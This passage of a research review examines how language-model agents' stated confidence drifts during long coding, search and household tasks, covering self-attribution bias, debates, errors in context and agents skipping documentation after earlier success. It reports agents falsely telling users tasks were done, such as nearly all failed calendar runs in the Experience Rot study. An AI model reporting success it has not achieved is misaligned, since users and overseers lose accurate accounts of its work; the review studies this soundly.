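The falling estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study carried almost no information about the outcome. The mean estimate for runs that later succeeded stayed within 0.05 of the mean for runs that later failed. For GPT and Gemini, the size of the drop had no significant relationship with success. For Claude, the relationship was weak and in the wrong direction, with confidence falling by 0.46 in successful runs and 0.38 in failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". If the models could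 detect which runs were in trouble, their confidence should have fallen more in those runs, but they seem to have lowered it regardless of how the run was going.

Each AUROC value in the table is weak evidence on its own because it is based on between 22 and 35 successes. The 95% interval for the AUROC of Claude's estimate before the run is 0.49 to 0.78. Kaddour and colleagues report that estimates made before the run ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch for all three models, but none of the differences was significant.

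Li and colleagues collected far more data on ranking by running five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on 646 questions with eight attempts at each. The questions came from BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions. The agents could search and read web pages, using up to 80 tool calls. The researchers divided every run of at least 11 steps into ten equal parts and computed AUROC at each boundary.

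Stated confidence was the best signal tested. Its score rose from 0.60 halfway through the run to 0.85 at the end, but almost all of that rise came at the last step, and the score was still below 0.70 when 90% of the run was over. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway score to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

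Li and colleagues propose path switching as the explanation, meaning that an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one of their examples, the question asks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent starts with 70% confidence in a search for headmasters who became ambassadors. It changes direction twice, and its confidence falls to 55%. Then it opens a page about Francis Bartels, the correct answer, and finishes at 95%. The early scores were weak predictors of how the run would end because they applied to searches the agent later abandoned.

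Such switches are common. By matching phrases such as "try a different approach", the researchers found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. These figures are undercounts, since a manual check showed that the method misses about a quarter of switches. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last switch in a run, but was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern isn't just due to hard questions causing more switches, since it also appears on easy ones. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

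But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching. Steps after the last switch are always nearer the end of the run than steps before it, and confidence becomes more informative near the end anyway. An agent that never switched might show the same improvement as it approached an answer. A test of switching itself would have to compare steps at the same distance from the end, some with another switch still to come and some without.

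The wording of the question may also weaken the signal. An agent's confidence in its current search step need not predict whether its final answer will be right, even if that confidence is well calibrated. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts on one model, and the signal was again weak in the middle of the task and strong at the end. But both prompts asked how likely the agent was to reach the right answer if it *continued along its current path*. An agent that expects to change course could reasonably give a low answer to that question and still think it will probably succeed. So none of the three prompts asked for the probability of finishing the task successfully.

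Halfway confidence was more informative on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Three of the models worked on both kinds of task, with these AUROC values:

| Model | Research, halfway | Research, end | Terminal, halfway | Terminal, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.852 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.851 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.855 | 0.655 | 0.851 |

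Li and colleagues suggest that terminal commands commit an agent to its path because they change files, while a web search does not change anything. In line with this, they found switches in only half of the terminal runs, with an average of 2.1 per run. Agents may also switch less in a terminal because it gives better feedback. A command that fails usually returns an error, but a misdirected search still returns ten results.

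Some of the difference might also come from task difficulty or run length rather than how the run is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates these effects for a small untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a text-based household game. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 over all steps. A rule that used only the step number, giving later steps a lower score, reached 0.82 because failed attempts last longer. Among attempts at the same task, compared at the same step, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.63. The terminal results have no such breakdown, so we don't know how much of the halfway signal reflects how the run is going.

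### Why the studies disagree

The clearest conflict is between the two coding studies. Their designs differ in several ways at once, and the research study differs from both:

| Study | Who estimates | What the question concerns | When | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | The working agent | Resolving the issue with the remaining calls | After every tool call | Rose for Sonnet models, fell for GPT-4o |
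| Kaddour and colleagues | Another instance, reading the record | Success of the run, including signs of confusion | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | Fell for all three models |
| Li and colleagues | The working agent | Usefulness of the current step | At every step | Unclear |

The choice of model matters, because Barkan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the Sonnet models the same question about the same tasks and got opposite trends. But it probably doesn't explain the conflict between the studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence rose in the first study, while confidence in the runs of Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation, fell by 41 points in the second. The type of task doesn't explain the conflict either, since both studies used software issues, although those in SWE-bench Pro were harder.

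A more plausible explanation is who makes the estimates. Barkan and colleagues' agents gave theirs within their own conversation, where they could see all their earlier work and estimates. An agent that has just estimated its chances at 80% may be less likely to drop to 50% a moment later, and models tend to rate work more favorably when it appears as their own (self-attribution bias). Kaddour and colleagues' estimator read the record in a new conversation, without earlier estimates of its own in view.

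Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favour patches written by the same model, using 25 tasks. GPT gave GPT's patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which the researchers read as self-preference. But Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. A simpler reading is that both judges preferred GPT's patches, which were right more often over the full set of tasks. The judge always received the patch as something to review, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent judges work that it remembers doing.

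The wording of the prompts probably matters at least as much. During the run, Kaddour and colleagues told the estimator to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause, and whether there were signs of confusion. Almost any long debugging session contains failed commands and wrong guesses, so an estimator looking for confusion will usually find some. For the finished patch, the researchers asked only for a review and a probability that the patch was correct, and the same models became confident again. When they told the reviewer to look for bugs, its estimates fell. Barkan and colleagues told the agent that they were testing its estimates, not its success on the task. If this had any effect, it should have reduced overconfidence, which makes the rise in the Sonnet models more striking.

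The timing of the measurements can also create a trend by itself. Barkan and colleagues averaged confidence after a fixed number of tool calls, whereas Kaddour and colleagues averaged it at fixed fractions of a run, which are known only once the run ends. Suppose an agent can search up to three times for a document, each search has an even chance of finding it, and the agent stops when it does. A calibrated agent starts with a confidence of 0.875, which drops to 0.75 after one failed search and 0.5 after two. Half of the runs end with the first search, a quarter with the second and a quarter with the third, so the average confidence just before a run's last search is 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.75. Confidence seems to have fallen by 12.5 points, and the agent looks underconfident, although it was calibrated at every step.

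This happens because the agent stops when it sees a good result, so a measurement taken shortly before the end always misses that result. Many coding agents work roughly this way, submitting when a fix seems to work. If an agent instead stops at a bad result, its confidence appears to rise. For example, if it must pass three checks, each with an even chance, and gives up at the first failure, its calibrated confidence is 0.125 at the start but averages 0.25 just before the last check it takes. Some of the fall that Kaddour and colleagues found could therefore come from the choice of checkpoints. It would be easy to test this by rerunning the estimator on the same records after 10, 20 and 30 steps, using the final outcome in place of an estimate for runs that had already ended.

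Averaging over steps instead of episodes also distorts measured overconfidence, because failed attempts are longer and contribute more steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the small model's mean confidence was almost the same over its first three steps (0.477) as over all steps (0.475), but its overconfidence gap was 0.28 for the first three steps and 0.42 for all steps. The gap was larger over all steps because only 6% of them belonged to successful episodes, compared with 20% of the first three.

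Of the three main studies, Barkan and colleagues' gives the most direct evidence of upward drift, because the agent itself answered, the question was about finishing the task, and every average covered every task. This evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that the confidence of Claude Sonnet models up to version 4.5 rose during software tasks when it shouldn't have. A study that crossed the two designs could show how much each difference contributes to the conflict. It would ask both the agent and a fresh copy of it both versions of the question, at the same tool-call counts in the same runs.

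### Confidence after an apparent success

None of the three studies grouped its confidence measurements by the number of subgoals the agent had achieved, or seemed to have achieved. They show how confidence changes with the number of tool calls or the fraction of the run completed, and an agent may make many tool calls without making progress. The rise in the Sonnet models' confidence could be a response to early successes, but it could also come from a longer context or from repeating earlier estimates and raising them slightly.

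Confidence can rise without subgoals. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the confidence of agents that discussed a question with one another. It rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Part of that difference may be a ceiling effect, since the discussions that ended correctly started with higher confidence. The agents that were wrong still finished at nearly 90% confidence.

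The closest thing to a test of apparent success comes from robotics. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, carry out 100 tasks in simulated homes, such as finding some bread, eating it and lying down. About half of the runs included at least one planned mishap, such as a dropped object or a door that didn't respond. In each round the agent reported which of the task's requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had made progress, and which requirements it expected to have met by the end. It also gave its confidence in each answer. The simulator recorded what was true.

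Each report of progress marks an apparent success, and agents often reported progress when nothing had changed. One agent had to wash its face and then eat bread, but it ate an eggplant and reported progress with 96% confidence. When another agent's bread fell to the floor, the agent concluded from its empty hand that it had finished eating.

When an agent reported progress and kept the same forecast from one round to the next, its confidence in that forecast rose on average. This was true of all eight models, whether or not the progress was real. The agent was usually forecasting that it would meet every requirement, so this is close to a rise in its confidence that it would finish the task. The rise was smaller after false reports, so the agents had some sense of which reports were doubtful. In the less common cases where an agent changed its forecast after a false report of progress, its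 estimate of how much it would finally complete rose by an average of 31 points, and its forecasts became 27 points less accurate.

So apparent success raises confidence, even when the success is false. Even an unreliable sign of progress justifies some rise, but Yang and colleagues don't compare the rise they found with how much was justified. They also compare each round only with the one before, so their results don't show whether any excess builds up over several apparent successes.

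Over whole runs, the agents increasingly overestimated how much they had already done, and late in the run their estimates were 11 to 22 points above actual completion. This resembles the earlier example of the agent that takes weak checks at face value. The researchers also offer a more mundane explanation, that an agent that has achieved nothing yet can easily report its progress correctly. Meanwhile, the agents' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, though they were still too high at the end. The agents had begun by expecting almost complete success, so their forecasts had little room to rise, and the mishaps gave them reasons for doubt.

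These results come from models of late 2026 and show that overconfidence during a task hasn't gone away. The newest models in the coding measurements date from around the end of 2025, and we can't infer from a household simulation whether newer coding agents would still show the rise that Barkan and colleagues saw in Sonnet.

In coding tasks, passing one step predicts passing the next. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on long programming tasks in which each step builds on the agent's own earlier code. Agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a passed step but only 14% of those that followed a failed one. Some of this gap reflects differences between models and between tasks, because strong models on easy tasks produce long strings of passes. Still, an agent that knew it had passed a step should be much more confident about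 the next one. Higher confidence after a success is therefore a sign of bias only if it rises more than the success rate does.

Barkan and colleagues may already have data that avoid this difficulty, though from a series of separate tasks rather than one long task. In another of their experiments, models received nine offers of small programming contracts in a row and chose which to accept. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether its code had passed. The researchers used all 512 orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so earlier contracts gave no information about whether the model could solve the next one. Any rise in confidence after a run of successes would therefore be a mistake. The published results average over all the orders at each position, which hides the effect of a streak, but one could regroup the same estimates by the number of recent successes.

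Within a single long task, the equivalent would be to mark in recorded runs when the agent reproduced the bug or first got a test to pass, then compute the overconfidence gap after one, two and three such events. The nearest planned work is *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026), which proposes to sort agents' confidence by type of action, such as retrieving information or running code, and to lower it when a tool's result contradicts what the agent expected. Sorting by type of action would show whether confidence behaves differently when an agent searches than when it writes, but it would not distinguish a retrieval that found the right document from one that found nothing.

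## Experiments that vary the record an agent sees of its own work

As the Claude Sonnet models worked through coding tasks and grew more confident, the record they saw changed in at least three ways: it showed more apparent successes, contained more of their own work, and got longer. To find out which of these raises confidence, an experiment has to change one and hold the others fixed. Existing experiments do this only in part, and mostly on short tasks. They give better evidence for an effect of authorship on confidence than for an effect of success.

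### Contracts won and lost

In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, each model received nine offers, one at a time, to solve a coding task. Before accepting or declining an offer, the model stated its probability of solving the task. Correct code earned a dollar and incorrect code cost a dollar. All earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the context, where the model could see them.

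The researchers drew the offers from 271 tasks that every model had solved beforehand and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two newer models. Because the trials covered every possible order, half of the tasks at every position were solvable. On average, a model that accepted every offer would break even, and one that always knew which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per offer.

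| Model | Mean confidence | Share of offers accepted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Fell somewhat | Fell to about half by the fifth offer | Rose |
| Other Claude Sonnet models, GPT-4.5 | Fell | Fell | Rose substantially |
| GPT-4.1 | Barely changed | Barely changed | Stayed near zero |

Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's mean confidence fell to the correct 50%, even on the ninth offer. Profits rose mainly because models declined more offers, since most became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

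In many of the large models, acceptance fell much more than confidence did. The models were risk-averse and accepted only when their confidence exceeded a fairly high cut-off, so a small drop in confidence made them decline many more offers. A small rise in confidence might have an equally large effect on an agent deciding whether to run one more test.

Average confidence fell or stayed level while the models were collecting wins, but this does not rule out upward drift. The averages cover both wins and losses, so they can fall even if every win raises confidence. Suppose a model starts at 0.80 and treats that estimate as if it came from ten earlier results, eight of them wins. A win then raises its confidence to 9/11, or 0.82, and a loss lowers it to 8/11, or 0.73. After four wins and four losses its confidence is 12/18, or 0.67, but after eight wins it is 16/18, or 0.89. GPT-4.1's average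 may have stayed level because its results did not affect its confidence, or because the effects of wins and losses cancelled out.

Regrouping the estimates by recent wins would help, but a model learns the results only of contracts it accepts, and it accepts more readily when it is confident. Trials with many recorded wins would therefore include too many in which the model was confident from the start. Grouping trials by the task order the researchers assigned would be safer, because that order doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Of the 512 orders, 64 begin with three solvable tasks and 64 with three unsolvable ones.

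A rise in confidence after wins wouldn't necessarily be irrational. The model had no information that half of the tasks were solvable, so a run of wins was fair evidence that the offers suited it, even though acting on that evidence made its confidence less accurate in this experiment. A stronger response to wins than to equally surprising losses would be a clearer sign of bias.

Even this comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of success, because a win also leaves an easier task and correct code in the context, and either might affect confidence. The model was also told to watch especially for contracts it had accepted and failed, as a sign of overconfidence, but was given no similar advice about wins. A cleaner experiment would drop that warning, keep the tasks and code fixed, and change only the message reporting the result.

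### How errors in the record affect later work

A model's record of its earlier work can affect its accuracy on the next step as well as its confidence. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on accuracy in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

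With an error-free history, the largest models tested without a thinking mode (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history grew. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because language models are trained to continue a text consistently with what came before, so past errors make further errors more likely. Smaller models lost some accuracy even with an error-free history, which shows that a long context lowers accuracy by itself. Larger models mostly avoided this loss, but not the loss caused by errors.

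Earlier errors had little effect on models that reason at length before they answer. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. It may also have helped that the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the context and that their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. For models without thinking, an instruction to check their own answers helped only partly, while removing earlier turns reduced the effect of earlier errors.

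A clean record can therefore be a good reason to expect better work. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time while its record is clean, and 85% of the time once the record contains an error. Before it starts, it has a 77% chance of getting the first five steps all right, so it should expect to get the sixth right about 93% of the time. If the first five do turn out right, that figure rises to 95%, and a two-percentage-point rise in the agent's confidence would be justified. Thinking models don't seem to do worse after errors, so for them this reason for a rise mostly disappears.

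The errors in this experiment did damage even though nobody pointed them out to the models. An agent that makes a mistake without noticing could suffer in the same way. It would see no errors in its record, but the mistake would still be there, so the agent would overrate both its finished work and its chances on the next step.

A false entry can also last a long time. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger of 400 records and number each line. In a follow-up test, Serval took one of the model's own lines, at around step 100, and raised its number by 10. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number and didn't recount. When Serval put a reminder of the correct number before each later message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. An agent might likewise carry forward a mistaken note that the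 login page works, though continuing a count is much simpler than judging a patch.

Neither of these tasks has an environment that the model can change. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) studies agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. In ordinary runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded less often when failed actions and error messages filled more of its context. That correlation doesn't establish that the text caused the failures, because hard tasks produce more errors and also more failures. The researchers therefore inserted or deleted failure text in matched runs, leaving the simulated household unchanged. Two of these edits lowered the success rate by 4.7 and 4.3 percentage points, so the direct effect of the text may be modest for agents that act in an environment.

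Removing the failures from the record doesn't necessarily help either. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that an agent can do worse with a cleaned record if the fault is still there. If the harness deleted the failed password-reset tests from a coding agent's context, password resets would still be broken, and the agent would have lost its reason to fix them. The agent might well also become more confident, and the harness would have caused that drift. The rise in confidence is a guess, because these studies of errors in the record measured the models' performance, not their confidence.

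### Betting after wins and losses

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) looks at streaks more directly, by having GPT-4.1 play a simulated slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The middle-income persona started with $500 and was told to seek steady growth while managing risk. It bet about $30 on average after two or more wins in a row and about $25 after losses. Dubedy compares this to the hot-hand fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of success will continue. The poor persona's bets hardly varied with its results, and the rich persona usually stopped too soon to have a streak.

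A simpler possible explanation for the $5 difference is that the player bets about the same share of its money each time. If the middle-income persona wins its first two $25 bets, it has $550, and a $30 bet is 5.5% of that, while if it loses them, it has $450, and a $25 bet is 5.6%. GPT-4.1 also didn't know the odds, so a few wins were some evidence that they were favorable.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by measuring each bet as a share of the balance. Six models played a machine that paid three times the bet but won only 30% of the time, so it cost them 10% of each bet on average. When the models could choose their bets, the share rose by an average of 28% after a win and 58% after a loss. Some of the rise after a loss is arithmetic, since even a fixed $10 bet became about 10% larger as a share of the reduced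 balance. But a large difference remains, in the opposite direction from a hot-hand effect. The models seem to have raised their bets more to recover losses than because they expected to keep winning.

Even the 28% rise after wins may not reflect growing confidence, because Lee and colleagues count any fall in the share of the balance bet as zero. A player who bet either 10% or 20% of the balance at random each round would show an average rise of 25% after wins and losses alike, since a quarter of the bets would double the previous share and the rest would count as no change.

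Betting on a slot machine is a poor measure of confidence in one's own skill, because the game involves no skill. Bets also depend on the money left and on the player's instructions. Dubedy asked the model for a confidence score each round, and it averaged 57 out of 100 when the model played on and 65 when it stopped. Dubedy takes the score to mean confidence in the decision rather than in winning. The contract experiment is better evidence, because the model bet on its own code, and a simple cut-off on its stated confidence, set separately for each level of winnings, reproduced almost all of its decisions.

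### Work that appears as the model's own

Experiments on authorship can keep the work the same and change only how it is presented to the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct on a ten-point scale. In the fresh-context version, the user asked the model to review the patch in a new conversation. In the other versions, the model rated the patch in the same response that contained it or in its next turn. The researchers ran the software's tests to find out which patches worked.

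When the model rated patches in a fresh context, its ratings separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn and to 0.89 when the model rated it in the same response. The ratings of failing patches rose most, so an agent that relies on its own review could accept more of its failures. In one setting of a related test on insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a bad patch when it appeared as their own work.

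Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In the test on insecure code, average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The bias appeared when the layout of the conversation implied that the model had written the code, and it was strongest when the model really had. Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Sonnet's own. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

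This is good evidence that authorship is a cause of overconfidence. Success can't explain the effect, because the models received no sign that their patches had worked. The finding is also consistent with the conflicting results of the two coding studies, where confidence rose when the working agent gave the estimates and fell during the run when a separate copy gave them.

This bias could explain the rise in overconfidence only if it grew as the agent's own work accumulated. A bias of constant size would make the agent equally overconfident from the first step to the last. Growth seems plausible, since at the first step there is hardly any work to be biased about, but Khullar and colleagues didn't test long episodes with many turns.

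The size of the effect on harder work is also uncertain. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw finished patches in a fresh context too, but ranked them little better than chance, so the patches in the newer test were probably much easier to judge. Those reviewers were heavily overconfident even though they hadn't written the patches in that conversation, so self-attribution can't be the only source of overconfidence.

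### Debates that both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that models grew more confident even though nobody reported any success to them. They ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and privately stated its chance of winning after each one.

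The models' average confidence in winning was 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so calibrated confidence must average 50% over both sides. Overconfidence therefore grew from 23 to 33 percentage points. This conclusion doesn't depend on who won, so it holds even though the AI judges often disagreed. It also doesn't depend on some models being better debaters, because confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

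In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. Each model had read its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both could have had good reason to expect to win, and Prasad and Nguyen are wrong to call this a logical impossibility. But such debates should be balanced by others in which both sides are doubtful, so the models' average confidence still shows a real bias.

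It is less clear why confidence rose. The debaters received no news of success, so success isn't necessary for drift. Each time, they could see more of their own text, which is consistent with authorship raising confidence. But they could also see more of their opponent's text, and a model's own share of the visible speeches fell from all of them after the opening to two out of three and then three out of five. If authorship was responsible, the amount of the model's own work mattered, not its share of the context. A longer context alone could also explain the rise.

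Arguing for one side may also raise a model's confidence. When the prompt told models to consider both why they might win and why their opponent might, their confidence rose by only about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. A coding agent has no opponent, but its record may resemble a one-sided speech because it spends much of an episode writing down why its approach should work.

### Reasoning, hints and empty turns

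A model's own reasoning can raise its confidence within a single answer. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave more than 15,000 exam questions to seven models, most of them small. Each model answered every question both directly and after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the probability the models assigned to their chosen option, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

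Reasoning also improved accuracy, so some of the rise in confidence was justified. To exclude that part, the researchers looked only at questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so its accuracy was identical. Calibration error still rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. Again, the models had received no sign of success. The study measured confidence by token probability, which may not behave like stated confidence.

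Adding real information and empty text separately gives a better test of the effect of length. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used two guessing games, one about everyday things and one about cities. Four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families received one hint per turn, made a guess and rated their confidence in it. The researchers compared the effect of the next real hint with that of an empty exchange, such as a question about whether the hint was valid and the answer "Yes".

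Across the eight combinations of model and game, a real hint raised stated confidence by an average of 2.5 points, while an empty turn lowered it by 1.0, so an extra turn alone does not generally raise confidence. The change after a real hint varied widely, from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 13. Confidence also had limited room to rise, because the models already stated an average of 69% to 91% before the extra turn, although their guesses over the whole games were right only 13% to 34% of the time.

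Another measure of confidence, the probability that the model gave to "True" when asked whether the guess was true, was more sensitive to length. In the city game, an empty turn raised this by 5.6 points on average and a real hint by 14.1. In the game about everyday things, an empty turn lowered it by 3.9 points. The researchers also asked a stricter question, whether the hints so far were enough to rule out every other answer. For Llama-3.1-70B in the city game, the probability of a yes rose from 14% to 28% after a real hint and fell to 3% after an empty turn. A coding agent might likewise answer more carefully if asked whether its tests were enough to show that the patch works, instead of whether the patch works.

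The layout of a conversation can affect a model's confidence even when the information stays the same. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the series of hints with one short summary, accuracy was about the same. But in the city game, the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87% to 73%, while that of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 81% to 88%. A harness that summarizes an agent's record, as many do when the context fills up, could therefore raise or lower the agent's confidence.

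The researchers had fixed the conversations in advance and the models only had to guess, so the models did nothing to earn these hints. The experiment shows how confidence changes with information and with the length of the conversation, but not how an agent responds when it learns that its own action worked.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model for its confidence in unfinished pieces of its reasoning, with and without extra context around the problem. On average, the model stated higher confidence in the same reasoning when the extra context was present. This may not contradict the result for empty turns, because one short exchange adds much less context than most agents accumulate. But it means that context length, or at least unfamiliar surroundings, could still be a cause of the rise in the Sonnet models' confidence.

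Extra text can also widen the overconfidence gap by making the agent's work worse. In Serval's ledger task, Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 20 runs of 400 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. If an agent's confidence stayed the same while its context filled with irrelevant text, the gap would still grow.

The experiment proposed earlier, which varies the successes displayed for a half-finished login patch, could also test authorship by using three kinds of record: passing tests that the agent ran itself, the same results presented as a report from the user, and file listings of the same length with no test results. Comparing the agent's own results with the user's report would measure the effect of authorship, and comparing them with the file listings would measure the effect of success.

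## Experiments on whether earlier success makes agents check less

Confidence and checking can change independently, so an experiment must count checks to show whether success makes an agent careless. The closest experiment so far is in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers let agents use a tool successfully, changed it without telling them, and recorded whether the agents looked anything up before using it again.

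### An earlier success and a silent change

The researchers built three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each has two versions that differ in one detail, such as the name of a field or whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. The agent sees a definition of each tool and can search the documentation or call a tool that shows what the service has stored. A request in the other version's format gets the same reply as a correct request, so no error message reveals the change.

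The experiments tested six models, including GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 but no flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In most runs, the agent completed one task, with up to ten attempts, and then received a similar task in the same conversation. The service stayed the same between the two tasks for agents with valid experience and switched to the other version for agents with out-of-date experience. A comparison group with no experience got only the second task.

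In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had already scheduled an event for Frank and Paul by listing them under "attendees". The calendar then renamed that field "guests". When the user asked for a security review with Grace and Erin, the tool definition given to the agent listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model correctly used "guests".

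The table gives the results for all six models together. A lookup is a search of the documentation that the agent makes before it first tries to change anything.

| What changed | Success, no experience | Success, valid experience | Success, out-of-date experience | Lookups, no experience | Lookups, out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field or value, given only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% | 100% | 1% |
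| Field or value, listed in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% | 25% | 6% |
| Meaning of a number, complete documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% | 70% | 0% |
| Meaning of a number, incomplete documentation | 63% | 100% | 23% | 35% | 1% |

When the agent needed the documentation and the answer was in it, the agent looked it up in 70% to 100% of runs without experience and in at most 6% of runs with experience, whether or not that experience was valid.

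In the last row, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning. Agents without experience had to guess the meaning, while the others had learned it from the earlier request. Experience raised success from 63% to 100% when the service stayed the same, and lowered it to 23% when the service changed.

The agents almost never noticed that they had failed. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience ended with a report that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, 405 of 438 did. Agents also report false successes in ordinary runs, so the silent change isn't the only cause.

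With complete documentation, agents that had done more earlier tasks succeeded less often after a change: 46% of the time with one earlier task, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Lookups fell only from 4% to zero, so the drop in lookups can't explain most of this decline. The main difference was that agents with more earlier tasks followed the old format more closely.

### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues then gave agents with out-of-date experience various warnings and aids. The calls in the table are the average number of times the agent called the model during the final task. For comparison, agents with valid experience needed 2.9 calls with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete documentation.

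| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| The same instruction, in the task message | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the task message | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
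| Each change returns what the service has stored | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Telling the agent that the service had been updated barely helped, even though the notice pointed to the documentation. An instruction to read the documentation worked almost perfectly when it came with the request, but only if the documentation contained the answer. When the documentation was incomplete, checking the stored result was the only remedy in the table that helped substantially, but it took more than three times as many calls as a run with valid experience.

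The service could also show the agent the stored result automatically, which used fewer resources but was less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong object and made no further attempt to change it.

### Is it confidence?

Skipping a lookup can be sensible, even though this pattern of success, less checking and then failure looks like growing overconfidence. An agent that has just used a tool successfully knows how to call it, and rereading the documentation is wasted effort if nothing has changed.

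When the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction to read the documentation raised the number of model calls per task from 2.92 to 3.55. After a tool had changed, it raised the success rate by about 53 percentage points. If a tool changes silently before one task in a hundred, the instruction adds about 63 calls per hundred tasks and prevents about half a failure. It is then worthwhile only if preventing a failure is worth more than about 120 calls. Preventing a failure such as a meeting that nobody gets invited to might well be worth more than that, but the agents had no information about how often tools change.

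In the "guests" error, though, the experienced agents seem to have copied their previous call. This saved no effort, because the correct field name was already in the agent's context. Avoiding the error didn't depend on looking anything up, either. Among agents without experience, only 7% searched the documentation for this kind of change, and nearly all succeeded by following the definition.

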